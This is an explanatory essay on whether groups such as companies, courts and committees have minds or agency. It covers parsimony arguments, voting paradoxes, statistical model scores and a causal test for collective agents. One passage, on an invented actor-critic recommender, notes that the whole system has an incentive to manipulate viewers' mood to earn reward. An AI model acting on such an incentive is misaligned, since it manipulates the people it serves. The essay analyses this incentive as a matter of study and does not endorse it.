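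This reply is good but limited. When naturalists decided that whales were mammals, the number of mammals went up but the number of animals stayed the same, so parsimony gave no grounds for objecting. The open question was whether whales have what makes something a mammal. Similarly, identifying a company's mind with its organisation shifts the argument from how many things there are to whether that organisation counts as a mind. Some metaphysicians would answer the parsimony objection more quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer proposes a razor, the "Laser", that counts only fundamental things against a theory, so anything derived from them doesn't count. If a company's states supervene on its members, they presumably wouldn't count either. Baron and Tallant object that scientists do not choose theories in this way.

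The company's beliefs and intentions are harder to redescribe, because the individual-level explanation contains no single item to identify them with. Sprevak and Statham argue that adding the company's beliefs would not increase the total number of beliefs if believing something only requires being disposed to agree with it when asked, because each employee would then already have an unlimited number. For example, someone who believes that her house has six rooms would also believe that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end, even if she never thinks about it.

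This argument gives the wrong result in a case where the answer is clear. Suppose a historian of Microsoft adds to her account a programmer called Victor, whom nobody remembers and who did nothing that the known staff didn't do. Victor is exactly the sort of assumption that Occam's razor should remove. But he would have an unlimited number of beliefs about the rooms in his house, and the staff already had an unlimited number of beliefs between them, so by this argument adding his mind makes the account no less simple.

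Nolan answers a similar worry, that a few million neutrinos might seem hardly to matter if mathematicians are already committed to infinitely many sets. He replies that we should count each kind of thing separately, so the number of sets has no bearing on neutrinos. Counting by kind doesn't help in Victor's case, because there are already infinitely many beliefs before he arrives.

A better response is to check whether one theory accepts everything that another accepts and more, instead of comparing totals. If it does, it assumes more, even when both lists are infinite. For example, the whole numbers include all the even numbers and others besides, even though there are equally many of each in the sense that they can be paired off. By this standard Victor's beliefs are an addition, and so are Microsoft's, unless they are identical with something already on the list.

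It may be more natural to count the subjects that have the beliefs, or their cognitive architectures, than to count the beliefs themselves. Victor adds one subject, with a new body and brain. Microsoft also adds a subject, but if its organisation is its cognitive architecture, this subject is made of people and procedures already in the explanation. So Sprevak and Statham don't need the unlimited beliefs, and their reply is stronger without them, though it depends on identifying organisation with architecture.

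### Counting words

Elegance concerns the theory itself. One measure of it is the number of primitive terms, which the theory uses without defining. Sprevak and Statham argue that a group-level explanation needs no extra primitive terms. Its purpose is to explain what makes some arrangement of employees a belief of the company, so it will define "group belief".

Claiming that such a definition is possible is easier than giving one. Even if someone did give one, counting primitive terms wouldn't settle whether the company really has beliefs. An individualist could take the definition as proof that talk about the company's beliefs is only shorthand, and a believer in group minds could reply that temperature is real even though it can be defined in terms of molecules.

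The other measure is length, and Sprevak and Statham think the group-level explanation may be simpler by this measure. Suppose a company decides to close a shop because of sales figures on a hard drive. An individual-level explanation has to include how the drive encodes the figures, how an employee reads, understands and accepts them, whether anyone had to translate them, and how her conclusion reaches her colleagues. The group-level explanation can be that the company retrieved the figures from its long-term memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar point in 1998 about Otto, a man who writes down the address of a museum in his notebook. They thought that explaining his trip by his beliefs about the notebook takes "one step too many".

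Whether the extra steps are pointless depends on what one wants to know. If the company closed the wrong shop because a translator misread a column heading, the short explanation leaves out the cause of the mistake. People also often save words by speaking of memory where there is none. A geologist might say that a river remembers its old course instead of writing a paragraph about sediment. A shorter explanation is easier to use, but it is less clear why its brevity should be a reason to think that the things it mentions are real.

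Sprevak and Statham conclude only that an appeal to simplicity is not enough to show that group-level explanation is inferior. They leave open whether Microsoft has a mind, and whether there is some other argument against it.

### Same kind or different kind

In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert examines the likeness that Sprevak and Statham took for granted. People use the word "jade" for two different minerals, and social scientists may likewise be using "belief" for two different things when they apply it to people and to firms. A natural kind, by contrast, is a grouping that is useful in scientific explanation. Rupert asks what evidence would show that a court's belief and a judge's belief belong to the same natural kind.

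Rupert's test compares how scientists model individual and group cognition. He calls the procedure "tweak and extend", and it has a precedent in physics. Physicists start with a simple equation for an ideal pendulum, then add terms for friction and an outside push. The resulting family of equations describes many other systems that swing or vibrate, which is good evidence that they are all instances of one kind, the harmonic oscillator. If small changes of this sort turned the best models of individual cognition into the best models of groups, that would be evidence that groups think.

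Rupert considers this hopeless with detailed models. According to one theory of human movement, for example, a circuit in the motor system receives a copy of each command to a limb and predicts where the limb will land, quickly enough to correct the movement. It would be astonishing if a company had anything that matched this in such detail. But Rupert also recognizes that demanding such a match might be chauvinistic. Perhaps groups have a different species of cognition, as long as it and human cognition belong to a wider kind.

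So he tries a model that assumes much less about what a cognitive system is. It starts with the mechanisms that have helped a person behave intelligently and measures how likely some of them are to contribute when others do. A mechanism that detects edges and one that works out shape from shading will nearly always both contribute when the person walks around a chair, and they also help with many other tasks. Mechanisms that often contribute together, in varied combinations, form the cognitive system, while a tool with a single use is excluded. One could adapt the measure for groups, for instance by taking three mechanisms at a time and calculating how much one of them changes the chances that the other two contribute.

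Many groups might pass this test, and Rupert worries that it is too easy, because some measure of this sort will pick out the lasting parts of almost any lasting system, including chemical ones. He therefore treats passing it as at most a necessary condition for cognition. If one adds stricter conditions, such as a particular way of processing representations, typical groups may fail again.

Rupert also doubts that groups are flexible enough. The US Supreme Court produces decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group, and each member can do far more than the group can. A person, by contrast, is more flexible than any of her subsystems. The contrast is real, but Rupert's choice of examples makes it look stronger. A large company designs products, sues its rivals and lobbies governments. The two sides disagree about how much of that flexibility belongs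 to the company itself and how much belongs only to the people who do these things.

Together with Sprevak and Statham's point about kinds, this creates a dilemma for anyone who believes in group minds. If a group's states are of the same kind as its members', they add no new kind, but they look redundant. Rupert imagines an appeal court whose members all vote to uphold a conviction although none of them thinks the defendant guilty. One judge is following precedent, another fears a riot, and a third has a theory about how courts should reason. As in Sally's case, Rupert concludes that a further belief held by the court would be gratuitous. If the group's states are of a different kind, they don't duplicate the judges' reasons, but they add a new kind, which even Lewis would want to avoid. It is also less clear why they should count as beliefs. In Rupert's own version of the dilemma, group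 states either are not integrated with the rest of science or, if they are, violate quantitative parsimony.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Neptune was a planet like Uranus, but it was not redundant, because the known planets left something unexplained. A group state could likewise be the same in kind as its members' states and still explain something that they don't. Rupert's court gives no sign of such a state, but he chose a case in which everyone's reasons are known and a vote settles the outcome. The dilemma therefore does not rule out group minds, but anyone who proposes one must show that its states explain something, not just that they are of a familiar kind.

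### Huebner's restrictions

Bryce Huebner believes in some group minds, but he too thinks we should posit them only when we have to. As Bill Wringe's review of *Macrocognition* reports, Huebner tells us not to ascribe mental states to a group in any of three situations:

1. Its behaviour results from an organisation that a few powerful or intelligent people set up to achieve their own goals.
2. Its behaviour "bubbles up" from simple rules that its members follow.
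3. The capacity that one wants to ascribe to the group is of the same kind as the capacities of the members who carry out the work.

A review in Metapsychology calls these restrictions plausible, and they are severe. The second rules out Schelling's segregating coins, and the third seems to exclude a company whose intention to build an operating system consists of employees' intentions to build one. Huebner in effect accepts half of Rupert's dilemma. He agrees that a group state is redundant if it repeats the members' states, and he looks for groups that can do something different in kind from what their members do. He thinks particle physics research at CERN is organised in a way that supports ascribing mental states to the group, unlike research in molecular biology.

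The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fails Huebner's test. Carol Rovane had treated it as an interesting case of group agency, because scientists at Oak Ridge often deliberated from the point of view of the whole project. Huebner replies that the organisation existed to realise Robert Oppenheimer's goals. But an organisation's origin doesn't settle how it works now. Oppenheimer's goals may explain why the laboratory existed without explaining how its many specialists arrived at a particular result.

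Wringe has a different objection. Huebner treats mental states as things scientists posit to explain behaviour, whereas people may ascribe them mainly to deal with one another. Someone who had to negotiate with Oak Ridge might have good reason to treat it as an agent, whoever set it up. That seems right about the negotiator, but it gives her a reason only to speak and act as if the laboratory had intentions, and Rupert could accept that.

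The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a "razor of silence", on which we don't posit unnecessary things, from a "razor of denial", on which we deny that they exist. If Oppenheimer's plans are enough to explain what Oak Ridge did, we don't need to mention the laboratory's own intentions, but concluding that it had none is a further step. Huebner's restrictions, as he words them, require only silence, while Rupert's argument ends in a tentative denial. Denial requires some reason to expect that group states would have left evidence if they existed. That expectation is reasonable if group states are supposed to affect behaviour, but less so if they are just the members' states under another description.

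### What people count

Philosophers recommend these rules, but people may judge simplicity differently. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether people count all the causes in an explanation or only the causes it leaves unexplained.

In Pacer and Lombrozo's first experiment, participants diagnosed an alien who had two symptoms. In one condition, a single disease caused both symptoms, and participants could choose whether to add an earlier disease that had caused it. In the other, two diseases together caused the symptoms, and the alien had either developed them independently or got both from an earlier third disease. Adding the earlier disease increases the number of causes by one in both conditions, but in the second it also reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Among the 36 people whose answers were analysed, 44 per cent of those in the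 first condition and 83 per cent of those in the second chose the explanation with the earlier disease.

The participants may have thought it unlikely that anyone would catch two diseases independently. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore ran a second experiment, with 291 people in the analysis, in which they showed participants the medical records of 120 aliens and varied how often each combination of diseases occurred. People's choices followed the records when one disease was behind the symptoms. When two diseases were, people chose as if they had started with a probability of about 0.69 for the explanation with a single unexplained cause. They favoured it more than the records warranted when the records were neutral or supported the other explanation.

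People's preference for explanations with fewer unexplained causes might help explain why group minds are tempting. Suppose a hundred programmers start work on the same project in the same month. Citing their hundred separate intentions leaves a hundred things unexplained, while citing a single intention of Microsoft's leaves only one. This is a guess, since Pacer and Lombrozo tested explanations involving diseases, not companies. The preference would also be a poor argument for group minds, because a disease can come before the diseases it causes, but if Microsoft's intention consists partly of the programmers' intentions, it can't be their earlier cause. An individual-level explanation can also start from a single unexplained cause, such as an email from one executive. Pacer and Lombrozo also found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what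 they had seen.

A long dispute about chimpanzees shows how hard it can be to say which explanation is simpler overall. Chimpanzees learn to reach for food in ways that a human competitor cannot see. Some researchers think the chimpanzees understand what others see. Other researchers think the chimpanzees have learned how to respond to people's behaviour, and need no idea of what goes on in anyone's mind. The first hypothesis assumes a richer ability but explains many experiments, whereas the second assumes less but, according to its critics, needs a new explanation for each experiment. A similar trade-off can arise when choosing whether to explain what a company does by the company's plan or by the separate plans of its employees.

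### Scoring models against data

When two hypotheses make numerical predictions, statisticians can measure the trade-off between fit and simplicity. A model with enough parameters, or numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data, will match almost any set of past observations. It will also match the random variation in them, so it often predicts new observations badly. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a model will predict, based on both its fit and its number of parameters. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober did much to develop this approach. It gives one good reason to prefer simple models that doesn't require the world to be simple. But Sober thinks no single justification covers every use of the razor, and that the justification for each use depends on assumptions about the subject.

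Two scores are in common use, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In their usual form, lower is better:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of observations. The likelihood, *L*, is the probability the model assigns to the observed data when its parameters are chosen to fit the data as well as possible. Its natural logarithm, ln *L*, is negative in the example below, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. Each score is the misfit plus a penalty for parameters.

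To see how this might apply to a group, suppose a committee of nine people has made 200 decisions to accept or reject a job applicant. The group model treats the committee as one decision-maker with three parameters: how strict it is, how much weight it gives to test scores, and how much its last decision influences the next one. The member model gives each member their own three parameters, 27 in total, and predicts the committee's decision from the majority of their votes. Both models have to predict the same 200 decisions.

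| Invented model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group model | 3 | −110 | 226 | about 236 |
| Member model | 27 | −95 | 244 | about 333 |
| Member model with a better fit | 27 | −80 | 214 | about 303 |

The member model's log-likelihood is 15 points higher than the group model's, which takes 30 off its AIC and BIC, but its 24 extra parameters add 48 to its AIC and about 127 to its BIC. The group model therefore has the better score on both. If the member model's log-likelihood were −80 instead, its better fit would take 60 off each score. That is more than 48 but less than 127, so the member model would have the better AIC and the group model would still have the better BIC.

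On one view, AIC and BIC don't really disagree, because AIC is meant for accurate prediction and BIC for finding the model that is most probably true. Many statisticians think the conflict is real and hope to learn which score does better over the widest range of cases. Thomas Kuhn thought how much weight to give simplicity was a matter of taste. So even with exact figures, people who apply the razor to the committee may reach different conclusions.

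If both scores favoured the group model, someone who wanted to predict the next decision would have good reason to use it. But the scores count parameters, not minds. If all nine members used the same three numbers, a model of nine separate people would have only three parameters, as many as the group model. The group model is also compatible with the members existing and thinking, even though it doesn't describe them individually.

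Which model scores better also depends on how many decisions are on record. Suppose the committee had made 2,000 decisions, and the first two models in the table fitted as well on average as before. The log-likelihoods would be −1,100 and −950. AIC would be 2,206 for the group model and 1,954 for the member model, and BIC would be about 2,223 and 2,105, so the member model would now have the lower score on both. If a better score for the group model showed that the committee had a mind, the committee would lose that mind once enough decisions were recorded. The scores change because the longer record makes it worthwhile to estimate 27 numbers instead of three.

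Researchers are already working on group-level models of this kind. *Poster at SPP 2026* (2026) describes a plan to model how groups divide up what their members remember, using the same principles that psychologists apply to one person's limited memory. The poster sensibly puts the group's "decision" to distribute the information in quotation marks, because a model that treats a group as if it decided can succeed without showing that anything in the group plays the part that a decision plays in a person.

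To find that out, a researcher would have to do more than predict the record. In the invented example, they could replace some members, or tell the committee that the test scores were unreliable, and see whether its "strictness" and "weight for test scores" changed as a person's standards would. Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise by requiring a simple causal model to predict the same effects of interventions as a detailed one. Passing such a test is harder than achieving a low AIC, though the temperature of a gas can also pass a test of this kind.

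## Formal results on voting groups and collective agents

Three judges can each hold a sensible set of views and still, by voting, give their court a set that contradicts itself. Suppose they must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law he is liable if a valid contract existed (P) and his behaviour broke it (Q), and not otherwise. The judges vote on each question:

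| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, but a majority rejects "P and Q", even though no judge has reasoned badly. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for P, Judges 1 and 3 form the majority for Q, and only Judge 1 accepts both.

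The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager treated such cases as a choice between two procedures. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on P and Q and derive the verdict from their answers. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, concluded more generally that majority voting on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers. They call this the discursive dilemma, because the group must choose between following its members on every question and keeping its views consistent. Mongin (2012) insists that the two problems are distinct and traces the later mathematical theory to the discursive dilemma.

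In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has a two-to-one majority, so if the company based its decision on those votes, it would make a sacrifice that all its members oppose.

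The problem can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions already bear on the answer, whatever the majority thinks by then.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the dilemma if it meets a few modest-looking demands. They consider a group of at least two people who judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Three of the demands apply to the group's judgements as well as each member's. The group and each member must accept either a proposition or its denial in every case (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept any proposition on the list that follows from the ones already accepted (deductive closure).

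The other demands apply to the rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's:

- *Universal domain.* The rule gives a result for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who holds which views, so two members could swap ballots without changing the result.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

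The proof needs little more than the judges' table. Anonymity and systematicity together require the court to treat propositions with the same number of supporters alike. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts the denial. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has not accepted the denial, and closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

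Larger groups with an odd number of members fail in the same way. If members are added in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both, the three numbers stay equal. A group with an even number of members fails when "P and Q" and its denial have equal support, since the group must then accept both or neither. So the theorem covers far more than majority voting. A two-thirds rule also fails, as does a rule that always sides with the minority.

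The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved an impossibility theorem about combining people's rankings of options. A companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares the two results and finds that they are related, though neither follows trivially from the other.

Real groups cope by giving up one of the demands. They may be able to give up universal domain if their members can stand in a row so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side of all who say no. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the majority's views are consistent too. A group gives up anonymity when it lets a chair decide.

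It can also give up completeness by requiring very large majorities. With *k* questions, the group accepts an answer only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then disagree with each accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all of them, and the accepted answers cannot contradict one another. With three questions and three judges, the court needs unanimity, so on the votes above it would decide nothing.

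List and Pettit admit that systematicity is more controversial than the other two conditions on the rule. A court gives up systematicity when its judges vote on P and Q and deduce liability from the results. This seems reasonable, because most people would think a verdict should follow from the findings behind it. But it is difficult to agree on which propositions to treat as premises, since one person may take as a premise what another takes as a conclusion.

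### From the theorem to group agents

The argument for group agents starts from a simpler fact than the theorem, which contains nothing about minds or agents. The three majority views in the judges' table contradict one another, so any court that answers all three questions consistently must hold at least one view that most of its judges reject. In the safety guard case, a company that reasons from its members' premises holds a view that none of its members share.

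List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot in general depend only on its members' judgements on that proposition, and must depend on their whole sets of judgements. Suppose that Judge 1 still accepts both P and Q, but Judges 2 and 3 now reject both. The judges still split one to two on liability, but a court that reasons from the premises would now clear the defendant, whom it found liable before. The votes on liability therefore do not determine the court's verdict, but the complete ballots and the rule for combining them do. So the group's judgement still supervenes on its members and their arrangement.

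In their 2011 book, List and Pettit built an account of group agents on results of this kind. According to Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), they hold that a state counts as a belief because of how it functions, whatever it consists of. A group is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to interpret its behaviour. This requires that its attitudes fit together and reliably fit the evidence, and that its members can act on them in its name. List and Pettit add that two groups whose members hold the same views can still reach different conclusions because they use different procedures. They infer that explanations which mention only the members are incomplete.

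An individualist can accept every step except the last. Anyone who has the three ballots and knows the rule can work out the verdict. The rule belongs in an individual-level explanation as much as the ballots do, since the judges learned it, follow it and could vote to change it. The verdict differs from what most of them think about liability because they agreed to settle liability by a method other than a majority vote on it. In Rupert's terms, adding a belief held by the court itself would do no distinctive explanatory work.

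*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related criticism. It reads List and Pettit as inferring, from the gap between a group's beliefs and its members', that facts about group agents are not "readily reducible" to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. It argues that neither conclusion follows. The case of the judges supports this for prediction, since the ballots and the rule are enough to predict the outcome. The claim about reduction is vaguer because of the word "readily". A reduction for a party with thousands of members and decades of recorded decisions would be very long, but its length would not make it false.

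Flanagan (2017) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. He argues that a group's intention must follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting, and that the results therefore show group agency to be non-rational, unlike the agency of individuals. On this view, the court in the table may be stuck with its contradictory answers. Rovane (2014), by contrast, thinks that List and Pettit cannot be realists about group agents and still treat human beings as the natural persons. In her view, rational unity always takes effort and will, and a group can achieve it, as can a whole human life or a part of one. If she is right, an individualist cannot assume that each judge is unified while demanding proof that the court is.

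### Strategic voting

Moen adds to the individualist reply by asking how members would really vote. In his main example, a committee grants tenure to a junior academic only if the candidate is good at both research and teaching. Member A thinks the candidate is good at both. B thinks the candidate is good at research but not at teaching, and C thinks the reverse. If everyone votes honestly and the committee bases its decision on the majority view of each criterion, the candidate gets tenure although B and C both oppose it.

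B and C can prevent this by voting no on both research and teaching. The committee's answers are then consistent, so the procedure for repairing inconsistencies changes nothing. Moen gets the same decision from two other procedures, one that gives priority to the vote on tenure and one that picks the consistent set of answers closest to the ballots. He concludes that the members' preferences control the outcome and that the procedure, which was supposed to give the group a mind of its own, makes no difference.

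This works well when members care mainly about the decision and know how the others will vote. It is less convincing for members who care about the reasons. When the vote on tenure has priority, Moen expects such members to vote for tenure so that the committee endorses the reasons they believe in. But B believes that the candidate teaches badly, and a vote for tenure commits the committee to the view that the candidate teaches well. B would want that only if B cared far more about research than teaching.

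Strategic voting also doesn't make the committee's views match its members' beliefs. Two of the three members think the candidate is a good researcher, but the committee has recorded that the candidate is not.

Moen imagines a party that will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions only if it accepts three premises, one of which is that emissions cause global warming. All three members believe this premise, but two of them oppose the cuts. These two don't know how the others will vote, so they reject all three premises to improve their chances of blocking the cuts. The party therefore officially denies that emissions cause global warming, although every member believes it. Moen argues that a group that misses obvious facts in this way is hard to interpret as a rational agent, and that only its members' motives explain the mistake.

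A defender of group agents could answer that human politicians also deny things they believe. But such a politician still holds the belief, and her private conduct may reveal it. The party has no such hidden belief, unless one counts its members' beliefs.

Moen concedes that if members did vote honestly, with no special concern for any one question, we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. He doesn't need to concede this, because the ballots and a known voting rule explain a verdict just as completely when people vote honestly as when they don't. The individualist case therefore doesn't depend on how often people vote strategically.

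### A causal test for agency

A consistent set of judgements is not enough for agency, because an agent also needs goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of some goal. This test also covers what would happen if someone intervened, whereas the statistical scores for comparing models measure how well a model fits a record.

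They use causal games, which are causal models of agents whose choices affect one another. Their version has two layers. One contains events, such as the price a shop charges this week and the number of customers who buy. The other contains the mechanisms behind those events, such as the shop's pricing policy and the way demand depends on price. One can change a mechanism, for instance by making customers more sensitive to price, and see whether the shop's policy changes as well.

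A utility function gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy *s* is a best response in a context *c*, meaning a setting of all the other mechanisms, if no alternative policy *s′* has a higher expected utility:

E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s′*, *c*] for every *s′*

Something is an agent with utility *U* if its policy is a best response in every context. For example, a shop that maximises profit would have to charge the most profitable price even when its customers or competitors changed. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use this standard of rationality, though their framework allows others.

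As it stands, the definition makes everything an agent. If the utility is 7 whatever happens, every policy has an expected utility of 7, so every policy is a best response. Even a brick then counts as an agent that always does as well as it could. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions only because it predicts nothing of substance. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts.

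That excludes the brick but still admits many other systems. How a river's level depends on rainfall may change when farmers upstream drain their fields differently. With a constant utility, the river would count as a non-trivial agent, because this dependence changes and every change is a best response. The definition is informative only when the utility rules out some of what the supposed agent might have done.

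### When many agents count as one

Suppose a shop has two managers, one who sets prices and one who buys advertising. A detailed model contains both managers, and a simple model contains one agent, the shop, which makes both decisions. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if it passes the following procedure:

1. Match each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model, without using any detailed variable twice. The shop's decision corresponds to the two managers' decisions. Some details, such as the managers' emails, may have no counterpart.
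2. Say how to translate the values, so that a particular price and a particular advertising budget make up a particular decision by the shop.
3. Say how to translate interventions, so that a change in the customers of the detailed model becomes a change in the customers of the simple one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model, let both managers respond, and translate the result. Then make the translated change in the simple model and let the shop respond. The two results must match, with the same probabilities, for every change that the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything.

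The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every change one could make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that members who share exactly the same goal can still fail the test. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two agents who each respond to the other can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the simple model has one, so the abstraction fails.

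It succeeds if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt, since both then choose 1. Whether the two make up one agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as what they want. In the colouring experiment, the students who earned $5 whenever the network was solved also shared a goal, but by this test a shared goal would not have been enough to make them one agent.

### An actor and a critic

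The method's clearest success is with actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). Such a system has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims to minimize its errors. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims for the reward itself, but the whole system seems to.

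In an invented example, a system recommends either a comedy or a documentary and earns a reward if the viewer then watches another programme. The comedy puts the viewer in a good mood with probability 0.9, and the documentary does so with probability 0.2. A viewer in a good mood watches another programme with probability 0.6, and any other viewer does so with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 for the comedy and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for the documentary, so the actor recommends the comedy.

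Suppose cheerful viewers start to go out instead, so the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 swap. The critic's predictions become 0.15 for the comedy and 0.50 for the documentary, and the actor switches to the documentary. A single agent that wanted only the reward would have made both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models produce the same choice for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part model. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model in 2023 without giving an argument for it.

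The one-agent model also shows that the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the viewer's mood, because changing it is how the system earns its reward. This incentive is easy to miss when looking at the parts separately, since a standard test for incentives finds it in neither the actor nor the critic. The case is a better example of useful group-level explanation than Microsoft's intention to build an operating system, because the goal of the whole differs from the goals of its parts.

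An individualist still has two replies. First, the detailed model, taken as a whole, predicts every choice that the simple one predicts. Second, the simple model leaves out the critic, so one could say that the actor is the only agent and the critic is its measuring instrument.

The proof also relies on a critic that predicts correctly for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. If the critic wrongly predicted almost no reward from the comedy, the actor would never recommend it. A critic that learned only from what happened would never correct this error, and the system would no longer act as if it wanted the reward.

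### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, the simple model must be a strong abstraction of the detailed one. Second, the members whose behaviour makes up the group's decision must have fixed policies, which never change in response to anyone else's. Third, the simple model must distinguish all the circumstances that the group's decision depends on.

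Under these conditions the group's policy never changes either. Any change of context in the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed model, and the members do not adjust their policies to that change. The probability of each group decision in given circumstances therefore stays the same, so the group does not meet the definition of a non-trivial agent.

The condition about circumstances rules out a kind of illusion. For example, a clinic's doctors might always prescribe antibiotics for bacterial infections and never for viral ones, while a simple model records only whether a patient has a fever. When bacterial infections become more common, a larger share of feverish patients get antibiotics, and the clinic seems to have changed its policy although no doctor has changed theirs.

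The result is sensible but narrow. It rules out an adaptive group made up of members who never adapt, provided that the description of the group omits nothing relevant. It doesn't cover groups whose members adjust to one another, which are the groups people are most tempted to call agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call the result a first example and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge.

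### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

The test need not give a simple yes or no. Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation to measure how closely countries resemble agents under different voting rules. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. The citizen gains from pollution at home, but by less and less as it rises, and suffers from the total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person.

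The simple model has only five countries, with utilities of the same form, and no citizens. The researchers then lowered *a* for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate such changes into changes in the countries' preferences, using 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 more for testing. The baseline in the table is a prediction that the changes have no effect. Errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

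| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when countries are modelled as agents | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level of pollution that gives them the highest total utility. Payments ensure that nobody gains by lying. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, so here a country is exactly an agent with the summed preferences of its people. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the fitting, not from any failure of the country to act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic but use it because they know the right answer in advance.

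Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens favour. There is no proof that a country must behave as an agent in this case, but the model's error is still low. This is probably because the median citizen has coherent preferences, and in a country of a hundred people or more, whoever replaces them as the median after a change will want nearly the same thing.

The third rule picks one citizen from each country at random and lets that person's preferences decide. On any single occasion, the country's choice is as rational as that person's. But the next draw may pick someone with very different preferences, so no fixed set of preferences fits what the country does over time. The draw can change the outcome much more than a campaign, which shifts everyone's preferences only a little. The model does worse than the baseline, perhaps because the network learned from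 accidents of the draw in its training data. The country behaves least like one agent under this rule, even though one person controls it on each occasion.

These figures are weaker evidence for collective agency than they look. For any five levels of pollution, some set of preferences would lead five rational countries to choose them. And the network, as Jørgensen and colleagues describe it, may use the changes in all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's preferences. A flexible enough network could therefore fit almost any voting rule whose results depend on the citizens' preferences in a regular way, whether or not the countries behave as agents, so a low error mainly shows that the outcome is predictable.

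A stricter test would let a country's preferences depend only on changes among its own citizens. Its responses to other countries would then have to come from those preferences, as an agent's would. A comparison with a network that predicts pollution directly, without using preferences, would also be useful. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism.

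### What a behavioural test leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues treat the group as a black box and test whether its behaviour is rational and goal-driven. They do not claim that such behaviour is all there is to agency, and many philosophers require more, such as members keeping track of one another's intentions. A group could pass the test even if nothing in it functioned as the group's own belief or memory, and passing would not show that the group was conscious. The test also differs from measures of synergy, since several agents can carry information jointly without pursuing any goal.

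The paper's models are also limited to agents whose policies have already settled into balance with one another. AI agents that learn at the same time may never settle, and their strategies can cycle. The models do not capture this, although the agents may be changing fastest just when someone wants to know whether they have begun to act as one.

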